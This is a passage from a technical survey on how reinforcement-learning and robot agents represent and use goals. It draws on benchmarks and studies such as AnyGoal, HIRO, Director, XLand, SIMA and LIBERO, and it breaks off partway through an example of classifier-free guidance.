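Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal, a benchmark published in October 2026, to find out whether this happens in practice. They trained world models on expert recordings of each of four standard tasks: crossing between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting a peg, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They then tested the models on eight variants with the same physics but different goals. In Avoid-T, for instance, the agent has to go to a corner without touching the block. Statistical checks confirmed that each position, angle and action in the variants was familiar from training; only the combinations were unusual.

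The tests covered five world models that work from images and three simpler predictors that receive the true positions and angles. The table shows the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded with four of the image models and one of the predictors. LeWM and SMWM learn their own image features, while DriftWorld generates future images. Each base task is in bold, with its variants below it.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True-state predictor |
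|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross between rooms** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Follow a set route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| **Push the T into place** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 93 |
| Avoid the T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack the T on its outline, rotated | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 71 |
| Push the T away | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 81 |
| **Insert the peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 74 |
| Avoid the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 92 |
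| Extract the peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17 |
| **Move the cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 30 |
| Move the arm only | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 95 |
| Grip the cube diagonally | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 19 |

Four of the variants require the agent to handle an object: stacking the T, pushing it away, extracting the peg and gripping the cube diagonally. Success was lower than on the base task in 19 of these 20 comparisons. The true-state predictor also got worse on all four, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain the drop. Some of it may come from task difficulty, since pulling out a peg could be harder than putting one in.

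When the agent only had to move through free space, the true-state predictor did as well as before or better. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because an action has much the same effect everywhere in free space, whereas the effect of a push depends on where the agent touches the object. The image models were less consistent. On Avoid-T, DINO-WM fell from 74% to 11%, while SMWM stayed at 85%. Familiar positions in new combinations can produce unfamiliar images, which some encoders may handle worse than others.

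To test whether the models were ignoring actions, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, varied the action, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less where the experts nearly always did the same thing, such as when the agent was still approaching the T. This fits their explanation, though a small change isn't necessarily an error. The SMWM results also fit their explanation. SMWM has much the same architecture as LeWM but also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, which makes it harder for the model to ignore actions. It did far better than LeWM on Avoid-T, but worse on the other two T variants.

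All the models in AnyGoal keep the goal outside the dynamics, so these failures come from what the models learned rather than where the goal enters. Preventing them would not require training data that includes every combination of state and action. Nam and colleagues show that a model can handle new combinations if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, the model has learned those dependencies correctly, and the data cover the combinations of those few variables. Exploration like Plan2Explore's can broaden coverage, but AnyGoal tested only models trained on goal-directed behaviour, so it doesn't show how much exploration would help.

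## Managers that set subgoals for workers

Most of the agents so far got their goal from a person, as a target cell, a reward vector, a score or an image. A hierarchical agent can also produce its own goals. One part, the *manager*, outputs a subgoal every few steps, and another part, the *worker*, picks actions to achieve it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes the usual arrangement, in which the manager learns from the task's reward and the worker learns to reach subgoals. Even an agent with a single fixed reward then holds a goal in a known place inside it, though only temporarily.

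Suppose the corridor robot has a manager that picks a target cell every two moves and a worker that walks there. The reward is in cell 5, so the manager learns to pick cell 3 from cell 1 and cell 5 from cell 3. If the reward moves to cell 1, the worker can still reach each target, because the way to each cell hasn't changed. But the robot will keep going right until the manager learns from the new rewards. A hierarchical agent can therefore pass the swapping test for subgoals and fail it for the final goal.

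### Feudal learning

Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze-solving agent with several levels of managers. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region. Two rules governed the levels:

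- *Reward hiding*: a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, even if the command was a mistake. Reaching the goal by disobeying earns nothing.
- *Information hiding*: each level receives only the command from directly above, and sees the maze only in as much detail as its own commands require.

Reward hiding lets the lower levels become competent before the agent has found the goal. It also makes them learn moves that the current goal doesn't need. The trained agent could travel efficiently from one quarter of the maze to another even when this wasn't on the way to the goal.

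Dayan and Hinton tested the agent in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, then moved the goal and let it learn again. On both tasks, the agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first but soon became much faster, though Dayan and Hinton had done little to tune either method. After the move, the lower levels could still navigate the maze, but the agent was slow to stop searching in the old place. The top manager's only command was to search, and no input gave the goal's location, so the managers had to unlearn the old location by trial and error.

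The lower levels have to learn to obey every command, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the method to be most useful where the tasks can change.

### FeUdal Networks: subgoals as directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks that play video games. Their agent chooses an action as follows:

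1. A shared network turns the screen into a code, which goes to both manager and worker.
2. The manager turns this code into its own learned state s and outputs a goal g. The goal is a direction in the space of these states, not a place in it.
3. The agent adds up the manager's recent goals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix φ. The result is a vector w of 16 numbers.
4. The worker outputs a matrix U with one row of 16 numbers for each action. An action is more likely the larger the dot product of its row with w.

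The manager learns by looking c = 10 steps ahead. If those steps went better than expected, training turns the goal towards the direction in which the state actually moved, and if they went worse, away from it. The worker receives an extra reward for having moved in the requested directions:

extra reward = average over i = 1 to c of cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

The cosine is 1 if the state moved exactly in the requested direction, 0 if it moved at right angles to that direction, and −1 if it moved the opposite way.

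The researchers chose not to train the whole network at once, with the worker's errors adjusting the manager's goals, because g would then be just another internal signal with no particular meaning. A version trained that way, without the extra reward, performed much worse.

The matrix φ has no bias, so it can't add a constant to its output, which helps prevent the worker from ignoring its goal. Suppose that for the corridor robot, w is a single number and the rows of U are 1 for "right" and −1 for "left". A goal pointing right gives w = 2 and a goal pointing left gives w = −2, so the robot moves in the goal's direction with probability 0.98. If φ could add a constant 5, w would be 7 or 3, and the robot would go right more than 99% of the time for either goal. Without a bias, φ can produce the same w for every possible goal only if w is zero, which makes all actions equally likely.

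This guarantees that the goal affects the action, but not that the worker moves in the requested direction. The guarantee is also weaker in practice if all the manager's goals share a component, because φ can extract that component, which then acts as a constant.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the agent solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while an ordinary agent of about the same size took over 300 million. It later scored up to 2,600 points. Two of its subgoals in the first room corresponded roughly to the ladder and the key, which other researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. In Frostbite it scored seven times as much as the ordinary agent, but it did worse in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

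Vezhnevets and colleagues also ran something close to a swapping test on the worker. They recorded goals that the manager had produced in Seaquest, a submarine game, and gave the worker one of them for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it surface for air. This shows that the worker responds meaningfully to its goal input, but the researchers mapped where the submarine went and didn't measure how often it did what the goal required.

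However, Vezhnevets and colleagues, unlike Dayan and Hinton, gave the worker the game's reward as well as a reward for following directions. A worker rewarded only for following directions did worse, so in the best version of the agent, some of what the worker learned is specific to scoring points in that game.

### HIRO and Director: subgoals as states

A direction in a learned space is hard for a person to interpret. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO, whose subgoals are desired changes in the agent's ordinary observations. If the manager outputs g in state s, the worker should reach s + g within the next ten steps. Its reward after each step is minus the remaining distance:

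r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

The agent also updates the subgoal as it moves, so the target stays in the same place. In the corridor, a subgoal of +2 from cell 2 means cell 4. Once the robot reaches cell 3, the subgoal becomes +1.

HIRO controlled a simulated four-legged robot. Its subgoals specified the robot's body position and joint angles. In Maze, the robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor. In Push, it had to move a block out of its way, and in Fall, it had to push a block into a gap and walk across. Gather rewarded it for collecting apples and avoiding bombs. Nachum and colleagues also replaced parts of HIRO with their equivalents from FeUdal Networks. The table gives apples minus bombs for Gather and success rates for the other tasks.

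| Task | HIRO | Reward for direction only | Learned goal space | Full imitation of FeUdal Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 3.02 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Maze | 99% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Push | 92% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fall | 66% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues suggest that raw observations work better as subgoals because the worker gets a useful reward from the start, whereas subgoals in a learned space mean little until the agent has learned that space. But the original code for FeUdal Networks wasn't available, so they tested their own reconstruction. HIRO's observations also already contained the robot's coordinates, an advantage that a game-playing agent lacks.

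Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, removed the need for coordinates. Their agent, Director, learns a Dreamer-style world model from camera images and uses the model's internal states as subgoals. These states are vectors of 1,024 numbers, too many for a manager to choose well, so another network learns to compress each state into eight symbols with eight possible values each. Every eight steps, the manager picks a combination of symbols, and a decoder turns it into a full state for the worker to reach.

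The worker's reward depends only on how closely the agent's state matches the subgoal the manager sets. The manager receives the task's reward plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

The world model can turn its states into images, so people can look at the subgoals. In one maze, Director's subgoals showed first a purple wall in the middle, then the object that gave the reward, and then the brown wall behind it. Heading for the brown wall took the robot onto the object. Director solved all four mazes tested, using a first-person camera and a reward only at the goal. An earlier version of Dreamer, which had no hierarchy, solved only the smallest.

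### How the interface fails

The worker is still changing while the manager learns what its subgoals achieve. Suppose the untrained corridor robot always goes left. If the manager outputs +2 when the robot is in cell 3, the robot ends up in cell 1, and the agent stores this as evidence that +2 is a bad subgoal. That record becomes misleading once the worker has learned to follow subgoals.

HIRO rewrites such records. It compares ten candidate subgoals, including the original and the change that occurred, and picks the one most likely to make the current worker take the recorded actions. Here that would be −2. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but it corrects what the manager learns about the worker. Without the correction, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Push and Fall. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*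 (2023) points out that an error remains, because the current worker may not reproduce the old actions exactly and so may never pass through the recorded states. Director doesn't need the correction because its manager trains in the world model with the current worker.

Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This helped in Gather but hurt in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed new skills as the robot reached new places. In another test, they kept training the worker but relabelled its experience with random subgoals. The worker learned faster at first but then stopped improving, perhaps because it had to learn almost every possible subgoal and not just the useful ones. If so, HIRO's worker does well partly because it specialises in the subgoals its manager tends to choose, and it might do badly under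 a manager with a different final goal.

A subgoal may also be impossible to reach. Dayan and Hinton needed a time limit for cases such as when a manager told a worker to search for the goal in the wrong region. FeUdal Networks use directions as subgoals partly because the worker can usually shift the state in some direction even if it can't reach an arbitrary point. Director's manager could choose subgoals much more than eight steps away, and it often learned to pick the most distant ones the worker could reach.

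Finally, one level may end up solving the task alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two ways this can happen when an agent learns both a set of sub-policies and a policy for choosing among them. A single sub-policy may solve the whole task, or the upper level may switch sub-policies at every step and in effect choose each action itself. Giving the worker the task's reward carries a similar risk. Hafner and colleagues argue that earlier agents' need for this reward cast doubt on whether their managers were useful. They withheld it from Director's worker to show that the two levels could succeed without it, although adding it improved performance further.

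The boundary between levels is also a problem for language-model agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses instability in training agents that write their subgoals as text. It builds on a system in which one model decides when to change the subgoal, writes the new one and chooses the actions. These subgoals are easy to read, but no separate worker network has to depend on them.

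### How much of the benefit is exploration

HIRO succeeded on tasks where ordinary agents failed, which might suggest that long tasks require a manager and a worker. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* on four tasks, including Maze and Push, with the same kind of four-legged robot.

An ordinary agent, with one policy and no subgoals, was trained alongside HIRO. Each batch of its training data was 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. An agent of this kind had made almost no progress on its own. With HIRO's experience, and with value estimates that added up rewards over three steps, it did about as well as HIRO on every task except Maze, where it was slightly worse. So the hierarchy had mainly helped to find good behaviour, and wasn't needed to represent that behaviour once it was found.

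The researchers then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring. In one, the agent switched at random between a policy that maximised the task's reward and one that moved it toward random places. In the other, it alternated among five ordinary policies. Each method roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Both worked better when the agent kept the same policy for several steps, which presumably took the robot farther than switching at every step.

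This weakens the argument that a difficult task will force an agent to develop an internal interface for subgoals. An agent may need subgoals to discover a solution but not to carry it out. However, Nachum and colleagues didn't test transfer to new tasks, where a reusable worker should help most. They also found that separate networks consistently worked better than one network with several outputs, so separating goal-reaching from reward-seeking helped somewhat even without a hierarchy.

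### Steering a pretrained model from inside

The designers of all these agents decided in advance where in the agent subgoals would go. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can develop something similar when it has no input for goals. They trained models to predict the next action of expert agents, which had to visit coloured squares in a particular order. One set moved around a grid, and the other controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The data contained no rewards, goals or task descriptions.

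Predicting an expert's next move is easier if you know where the expert is going. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the current subgoal from the grid model's activations. With four possible subgoals, accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. The classifiers assigned higher probability to the correct subgoal as the expert's route made it clearer.

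Being able to read a subgoal doesn't show that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the activations. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U that alters the activations e in one layer:

e ← e + Ue

The model's own weights did not change. Switching on the matrices in the right order made the model complete sequences longer than any in its training data, with the subgoals in new orders. On the grid, the new task was 12 squares long, compared with six for the training tasks. The intervention worked best in the middle of the network, although subgoals remained readable in later layers. This matters for the location test because the best place to read a goal may not be the best place to change it.

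Those matrices required labels for the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to find them without labels. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder looks at the model's activations over the whole recorded episode, including the future, and proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers.
2. A switch β between 0 and 1 decides whether to adopt the new code or keep the old one: zₜ = βz̃ₜ + (1 − β)zₜ₋₁.
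3. A decoder turns zₜ into a matrix U, which alters the activations as before.

The metacontroller learns to improve the model's predictions of the expert's actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry. Its training includes no information about when subgoals change and no penalty for frequent switching. Even so, the switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to about 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal.

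The evidence that each code stands for a particular subgoal is weaker. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the four-legged robot reached a given colour, then inserted them in new situations. Inserting such a code partway through an episode raised the robot's success at reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. In another test, the robot had to go straight from one colour to another in an order that never occurred in training, and inserting codes raised its success from 10% to 24%. The codes carry over to new situations, but the robot still failed in most attempts. Some failures may come from the codes themselves, which the researchers obtained by random sampling.

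The separation disappeared when they trained the base model and the metacontroller together. For most settings of the information penalty, the metacontroller switched only once, at the beginning of the episode. The joint system still minimised its training objective, but without dividing behaviour into subgoals. This looks like the old problem of one level of a hierarchy taking over the whole task. A base model that is free to change can learn to move from one subgoal to the next without the metacontroller. Freezing the base model forces the metacontroller to use the structure the base model already has.

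Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes for reinforcement learning. They replaced the encoder, which requires future data as input, with a new policy that chooses a code and keeps it until the switch fires. They rewarded the agent only for completing a whole sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning failed because the pretrained model had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sequence by varying individual actions. The new policy reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives, including the jointly trained version, learned the task within a million episodes.

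By the origin test, training did produce separable subgoals here without a designed goal input. But the model had learned from experts performing many different tasks, all built from the same few subgoals, and inferring the current subgoal improved its predictions. An agent that learns from one fixed reward has no such variety of goals to tell apart. The tasks were also small, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave larger models to future work. In separate research, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) selects neurons in a pretrained robot model that are associated with words such as "up" and "left". A controller then adjusts how strongly to stimulate them while the robot moves. One version of the controller uses reinforcement learning.

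### Changing the manager's own goal

An agent can be hard to redirect even if its worker accepts new subgoals. If someone overwrote one of Director's subgoals, the worker would head for the new state for up to eight steps, and then the manager would choose another subgoal for its original task. A lasting change would require replacing every subgoal the manager chose. The images also show only where the agent is heading next, not its overall task. Giving Director a new task would mean retraining its reward head and its manager, though the worker might need little change. The policy that Kobayashi and colleagues trained to choose codes would also need retraining for a new sequence, because it learned only one.

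HIRO's manager receives the final target's location as an input. In Maze, the researchers chose a new target at random for each training episode, so using this input could help the manager. However, they tested it only on reaching the far end of the corridor, so the 99% success rate doesn't measure how well it handled other targets. In Push and Fall, the target never moved, so the manager could learn the task without using this input.

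*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) makes the final goal replaceable by planning at both levels. One world model predicts far ahead in large steps, and its predictions become subgoals for a second model that plans the detailed movements. The user supplies the final goal as an image, and neither level needs a reward or a policy trained for that task. With this method, a real robot arm picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in 70% of attempts, compared with 0% for a single-level planner.

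## Game-playing agents trained on many goals

HIRO's manager could ignore its goal input in tasks where the target never moved. The same problem arises when one network learns hundreds of tasks. The network has to pursue different goals in different tasks, but its surroundings alone may be enough to identify the task. To find out whether it uses a goal input, researchers have to give it different goals in the same surroundings.

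### XLand: goals built from predicates

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents on many goals in XLand, DeepMind's collection of simulated 3D worlds. Two or three players explore a landscape, move objects and often compete. Each player's goal consists of *predicates*, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". Four relations (near, see, on and hold) connect nine objects, five floor colours and the players, which gives 212 predicates.

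A goal has up to three options, each with up to three predicates. The player earns a reward of 1 at every time step when all the predicates in at least one option are true:

r(s) = max over options of [ min over the option's predicates of φ(s) ]

where φ(s) is 1 if the predicate is true in state s and 0 if it is false. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or have the black pyramid on the orange floor". A player who holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one scores min(1, 0) = 0 on the first option. If the pyramid happens to be on the orange floor, the second option scores 1, so the reward is 1.

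These rules allow more than 10¹⁸ goals. The agent, a predecessor of the adaptive agent AdA, receives a camera image, a signal about what it is holding, and its own goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals. Each evaluation world contained one object of every colour and shape, so the agent couldn't infer its goal from the objects present.

### The goal-attention network

The network keeps the goal out of its memory and brings it in later:

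1. A recurrent network turns the observations so far into a memory vector h. It does not receive the goal.
2. A small predictor estimates from h which of the goal's predicates are true at the moment. Call these estimates p.
3. Another network turns the goal g into a vector f(g). The agent uses p and f(g) together as a query that picks out relevant parts of h, an operation called attention.
4. The agent repeats step 3 for each option on its own, and estimates the return from pursuing only that option. If an option looks better than the goal as a whole, the agent acts on the result for that option.

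In symbols, the agent computes

ĥᵢ = attention(h, [p, f(gᵢ)])

v̂ᵢ = value(ĥᵢ)

where g₀ is the whole goal and g₁, g₂ and so on are its options. Step 4 relies on the fact that a player who may do A or B can always ignore B. The best possible return for the whole goal is therefore at least as high as the best return for any single option. The trained agent's own estimates respected this rule about 90% of the time.

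In one episode, the agent could put a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere, among other options. At first it could see the pyramid and the floor, and its estimate for the whole goal was close to its estimate for the floor option. After about 2.5 seconds it saw the yellow sphere, its estimate for the sphere option jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

This is a cleaner division than in contrastive reinforcement learning, where the policy can mix state and goal from its first layer. When Stooke and colleagues replaced the goal-attention network with a simpler one, performance fell by about 30%, so the division helped, but the agent could learn without it.

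Even here, h isn't entirely independent of the goal. The agent's goal affects where it goes and therefore what it observes, so the memory could contain information about the goal. Training also shapes h to be useful for the goals the agent practises.

### New games and swapped goals

Stooke and colleagues tested the agent on 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of co-players. They excluded from training any game that matched a test game or differed from it only in the colours of the objects. They expressed each score as a percentage of the best score that a mixture of their trained agents could achieve on that game. The agent's median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on 90% of the tasks. It earned some reward in 95% of the tasks, and the rest were impossible for people too.

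The agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 on 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Some of its failures came from gaps in its knowledge of the world. For example, it walked into a chasm it couldn't climb out of, because every place in its training worlds had a way out.

The rule for test games still allows the agent to have practised its own goal in training. A game is a set of goals, one per player, so the agent could have pursued the same goal against an opponent with a different one. Stooke and colleagues confirm that this happened with hide and seek. The agent never trained on the full game, but it did train with the goal of seeing an opponent who was trying to do something else.

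They also tested goal swapping directly. They picked 500 tasks with a single predicate as the goal, gave the agent one goal for the first third of an extended episode, and then replaced it with another. The agent had never experienced a change of goal during an episode, but it did almost exactly as well as an agent whose memory they wiped when the goal changed.

The old goal therefore had no lasting effect that interfered with the new one, but the memory also gave little or no advantage. An agent that had stored where things were while pursuing its first goal should have reached the second one sooner than an agent starting with a blank memory. The tasks may have been too easy for memory to help, since they had only one predicate and the other players stood still.

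### What new combinations show

The XLand agent has more than 10¹⁸ possible goals, so it can't store a separate policy for each one, as the lookup robot in the corridor did. It must build its behaviour for a new goal from something it has already learned.

However, those pieces could be habits. An agent might learn one skill for each of the 212 predicates, along with rules for combining them. To hold the purple sphere near the yellow sphere, it would use its skill for fetching the purple one and then its skill for approaching the yellow one. It would do well on many new combinations without having one shared store of knowledge that it uses for every goal.

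Goals whose parts interfere with each other are more revealing. In one task, the black cube and the yellow cube each had to be near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is to put the purple cube in the middle of a row. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and kept rearranging them until it found a layout that worked, after about 50 seconds. Then it stopped. It apparently recognised success without seeing its reward, but it found the solution by trial and error. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent experiments like this when it doesn't know what to do.

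They also tested what information the network held by clustering its activations and checking whether the clusters predicted various facts with at least 80% accuracy. Clusters from the memory predicted whether the agent was holding something, but clusters from the goal vector did not. The goal vector's clusters did predict the number of options in the goal, while those from the output of the attention step did not. These results fit the roles these parts were designed to have.

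In the parts of the agent they examined, they found none that represented whether each of the goal's predicates was true, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. They conclude that the agent attends mainly to what matters for its current option. That would count against it on the sharing test, since knowledge the agent keeps only while it is useful for one goal isn't available for the next. But clustering could miss information that affects only a small part of the activations. A stronger test would corrupt one item in the agent's memory, such as the position of a ramp, as with the two corridor robots.

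### Agents that recognise the game

Other generalist agents learn many tasks but rarely face different goals in the same scene. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) trained one network on recordings of many Atari games, which differ in their dynamics, rewards and what the player controls. The network played close to human level on multiple games, according to *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its explicit goal input is the return-to-go, which specifies how much reward to aim for but not what earns it. The right target return differs between games, and *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) calculates one for each game from the recorded data without retraining the network.

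*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind model trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Whether Gato outputs text, button presses or joint movements depends on its context, which can include a prompt such as a demonstration of the task.

These agents show that one network can hold many skills, but not that its knowledge is separate from its goals, because the two change together from game to game. A Pong screen is enough to identify the goal as returning the ball, so the network doesn't need to represent anything else a player might do with the paddle.

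Suppose the corridor robot trains in two corridors. In the blue one the reward is always in cell 5, and in the red one it is always in cell 1. It might learn a map and a goal for each corridor, or just "right if blue, left if red". Both solutions earn the full reward. In general, if the goal in training is always some function f of what the agent observes, then a policy that ignores its goal input can do everything that a goal-conditioned policy does:

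π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, f(s)) = π′(a | s)

No amount of testing on the same pairs of scene and goal can distinguish between them. The test has to use a new pair, such as asking for cell 1 in the blue corridor. For an Atari agent, this might mean asking it to lose at Pong or to keep a rally going as long as possible.

A prompt could in principle specify such a goal if the training data included several goals for the same scene. But if each environment has its own prompt, a network may use the prompt only to identify which environment it is in.

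### SIMA: instructions in many games

SIMA, another DeepMind agent, receives instructions in ordinary language, such as "go to your ship". It sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes training SIMA to copy people playing in more than ten 3D games and research environments. Most instructions take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

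The developers recognised that an agent can sometimes infer its task from the scene alone. If it sees a carrot, a knife and a cutting board, it can guess that it should cut the carrot. They therefore aimed for test scenes that allow several actions, ideally with several instructions for the same starting point. In some tests, they interrupted one instruction with another to see whether the agent would switch.

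They also trained a version of SIMA with no language input, to find out how often an agent succeeds just by doing something plausible. On a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, judged by expert players, the results were:

| Player | Success |
|---|---|
| SIMA without instructions | 11% |
| SIMA | 34% |
| Experienced human players | 60% |

SIMA was clearly using its instructions, because it succeeded three times as often as the version without them. That version still succeeded 11% of the time, so an agent can sometimes complete the instructed task without seeing the instruction.

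The developers trained separate agents on all but one environment and tested each on the one left out. These agents nearly always did better than the version without language that had trained on the game. In Goat Simulator 3, the agent that had not trained on the game did about as well overall as a specialist trained only on it. The specialist was better at skills specific to the game, and the other agent was better at skills common to many games, such as walking downhill. Some knowledge therefore carried over between environments, but skills such as steering with a mouse would carry over whether or not the agent stored its goals separately.

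*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor to SIMA based on Gemini, Google's family of large multimodal models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. In Minecraft, which it had not trained to play, it succeeded at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while the first SIMA succeeded at two. The tasks are hard for beginners. People new to Minecraft succeeded at about 19% of the tasks in a sample of 16, and first-time players of ASKA, a Viking survival game that was also new to SIMA 2, succeeded at about 32% of 25 tasks.

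SIMA 2 can follow instructions unlike any in its gameplay data. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned in words that this meant the red house and walked there. It could also follow instructions in French or in emojis, though its gameplay data were in English. However, this flexibility may come mainly from translating an unfamiliar instruction into a familiar goal, such as going to the red house, which the agent may already have had the skills to achieve.

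SIMA 2 needed training on gameplay to connect its knowledge of language and the world to its actions. Without such training, the same type of Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%.

One stage of SIMA 2's training directly addresses the problem with Atari agents. The developers put people into random game situations and asked them to suggest several tasks a player could do from there. SIMA 2 then practised tasks like these by reinforcement learning, so the same situation could come with different instructions, and it would have received less reward if it had ignored them.

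In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as DeepMind's generalist game agent and described a new research programme that begins in an offline copy of the space game EVE Online. In October, *Googles nye KI-agenter fullførte Minecraft på egen hånd* (Knudsen, 2026) reported that new Google agents had completed Minecraft on their own. Completing a game is a single goal, so this is little evidence about whether an agent can switch to other goals.

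### When the scene predicts the instruction

The strongest evidence that agents can ignore a goal input comes from robotics. *Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes its four parts. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout of the objects, LIBERO-Object varies which objects are present, LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies the goal, and LIBERO-Long varies all three.

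Models often score above 90% on these tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that such scores mostly reflect memorised links between training situations and movements rather than an understanding of the instructions.

The instruction matters most in LIBERO-Goal, because the scene looks the same for every task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with an empty command such as "do something". The table shows the success rates of the model π0, alone and with each of two methods meant to make it use language more reliably.

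| Tasks | π0 | With Residual Affordance Steering | With Monte Carlo Syntactic Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 29.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 43.4% | 96.2% | 48.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 30.2% | 69.4% | 43.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 2.2% | 5.4% | 9.0% |

Without a meaningful instruction, π0 still completed 29–43% of the tasks in three of the parts of LIBERO, so it must have been using the scene to choose what to do. In LIBERO-Goal, where one scene supports ten goals, picking a goal at random and carrying it out perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, and none of the versions did better.

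The methods greatly raise success in the first three rows, which is useful if a robot's instructions are sometimes garbled. But a robot that completes 96% of its tasks when told to "do something" is getting its goal from the scene, so those high scores are evidence against the model's goal being separable.

Deleting the instruction tests whether a model can manage without it, while swapping it tests whether the model follows the instruction or the scene when they disagree. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a swap test with 21,350 episodes on the model OpenVLA-OFT. The experimenters kept the starting scene fixed and gave the model the instruction for another task possible in that scene. In LIBERO-Goal, the model followed the new instruction. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the layout predicts the task, it ignored the instruction and did the usual task.

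So the same model, with the same kind of goal input, passed the swapping test in one set of tasks and failed it in another, depending on whether using the input had helped it during training.

### Rewording, and possible remedies

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models under seven kinds of change, including camera position, lighting and instruction wording. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at 99.0% of the LIBERO-Object tasks but only 53.2% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks. It scored 93.9% on LIBERO-Goal when only the lighting changed, so the difficulty of those tasks doesn't explain the gap by itself. The model seems to have depended on the exact wording in LIBERO-Goal, where it most needed the instruction.

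A high score with reworded instructions is therefore ambiguous, because the model may understand the new wording or its behavior may not depend on the wording at all. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8% overall on the same benchmark and 91.2% with reworded instructions, ahead of the other models it was compared with. This is clear progress in coping with changes, but only tests with swapped instructions would show that the words determine the goal.

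*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) builds the separation into its system's design. A planner breaks the instruction into simpler commands, and a separate module produces the movements. The movement module never receives the original wording, so rewording can't affect it directly. The system ranked fourth of 14 models on LIBERO-Plus, and its total score was 18.3 points higher than that of the most similar earlier design. Like the worker in a hierarchical agent, though, the movement module still has to learn to follow the commands it receives.

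SIMA's developers used another remedy, *classifier-free guidance*, which changes how a trained agent chooses its actions. The agent scores each action twice, with and without the instruction, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without instruction)

Suppose the corridor robot usually trained on going right, and its instruction is now "go left". The scores below are for λ = 1.

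| Action | Without instruction | With instruction | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

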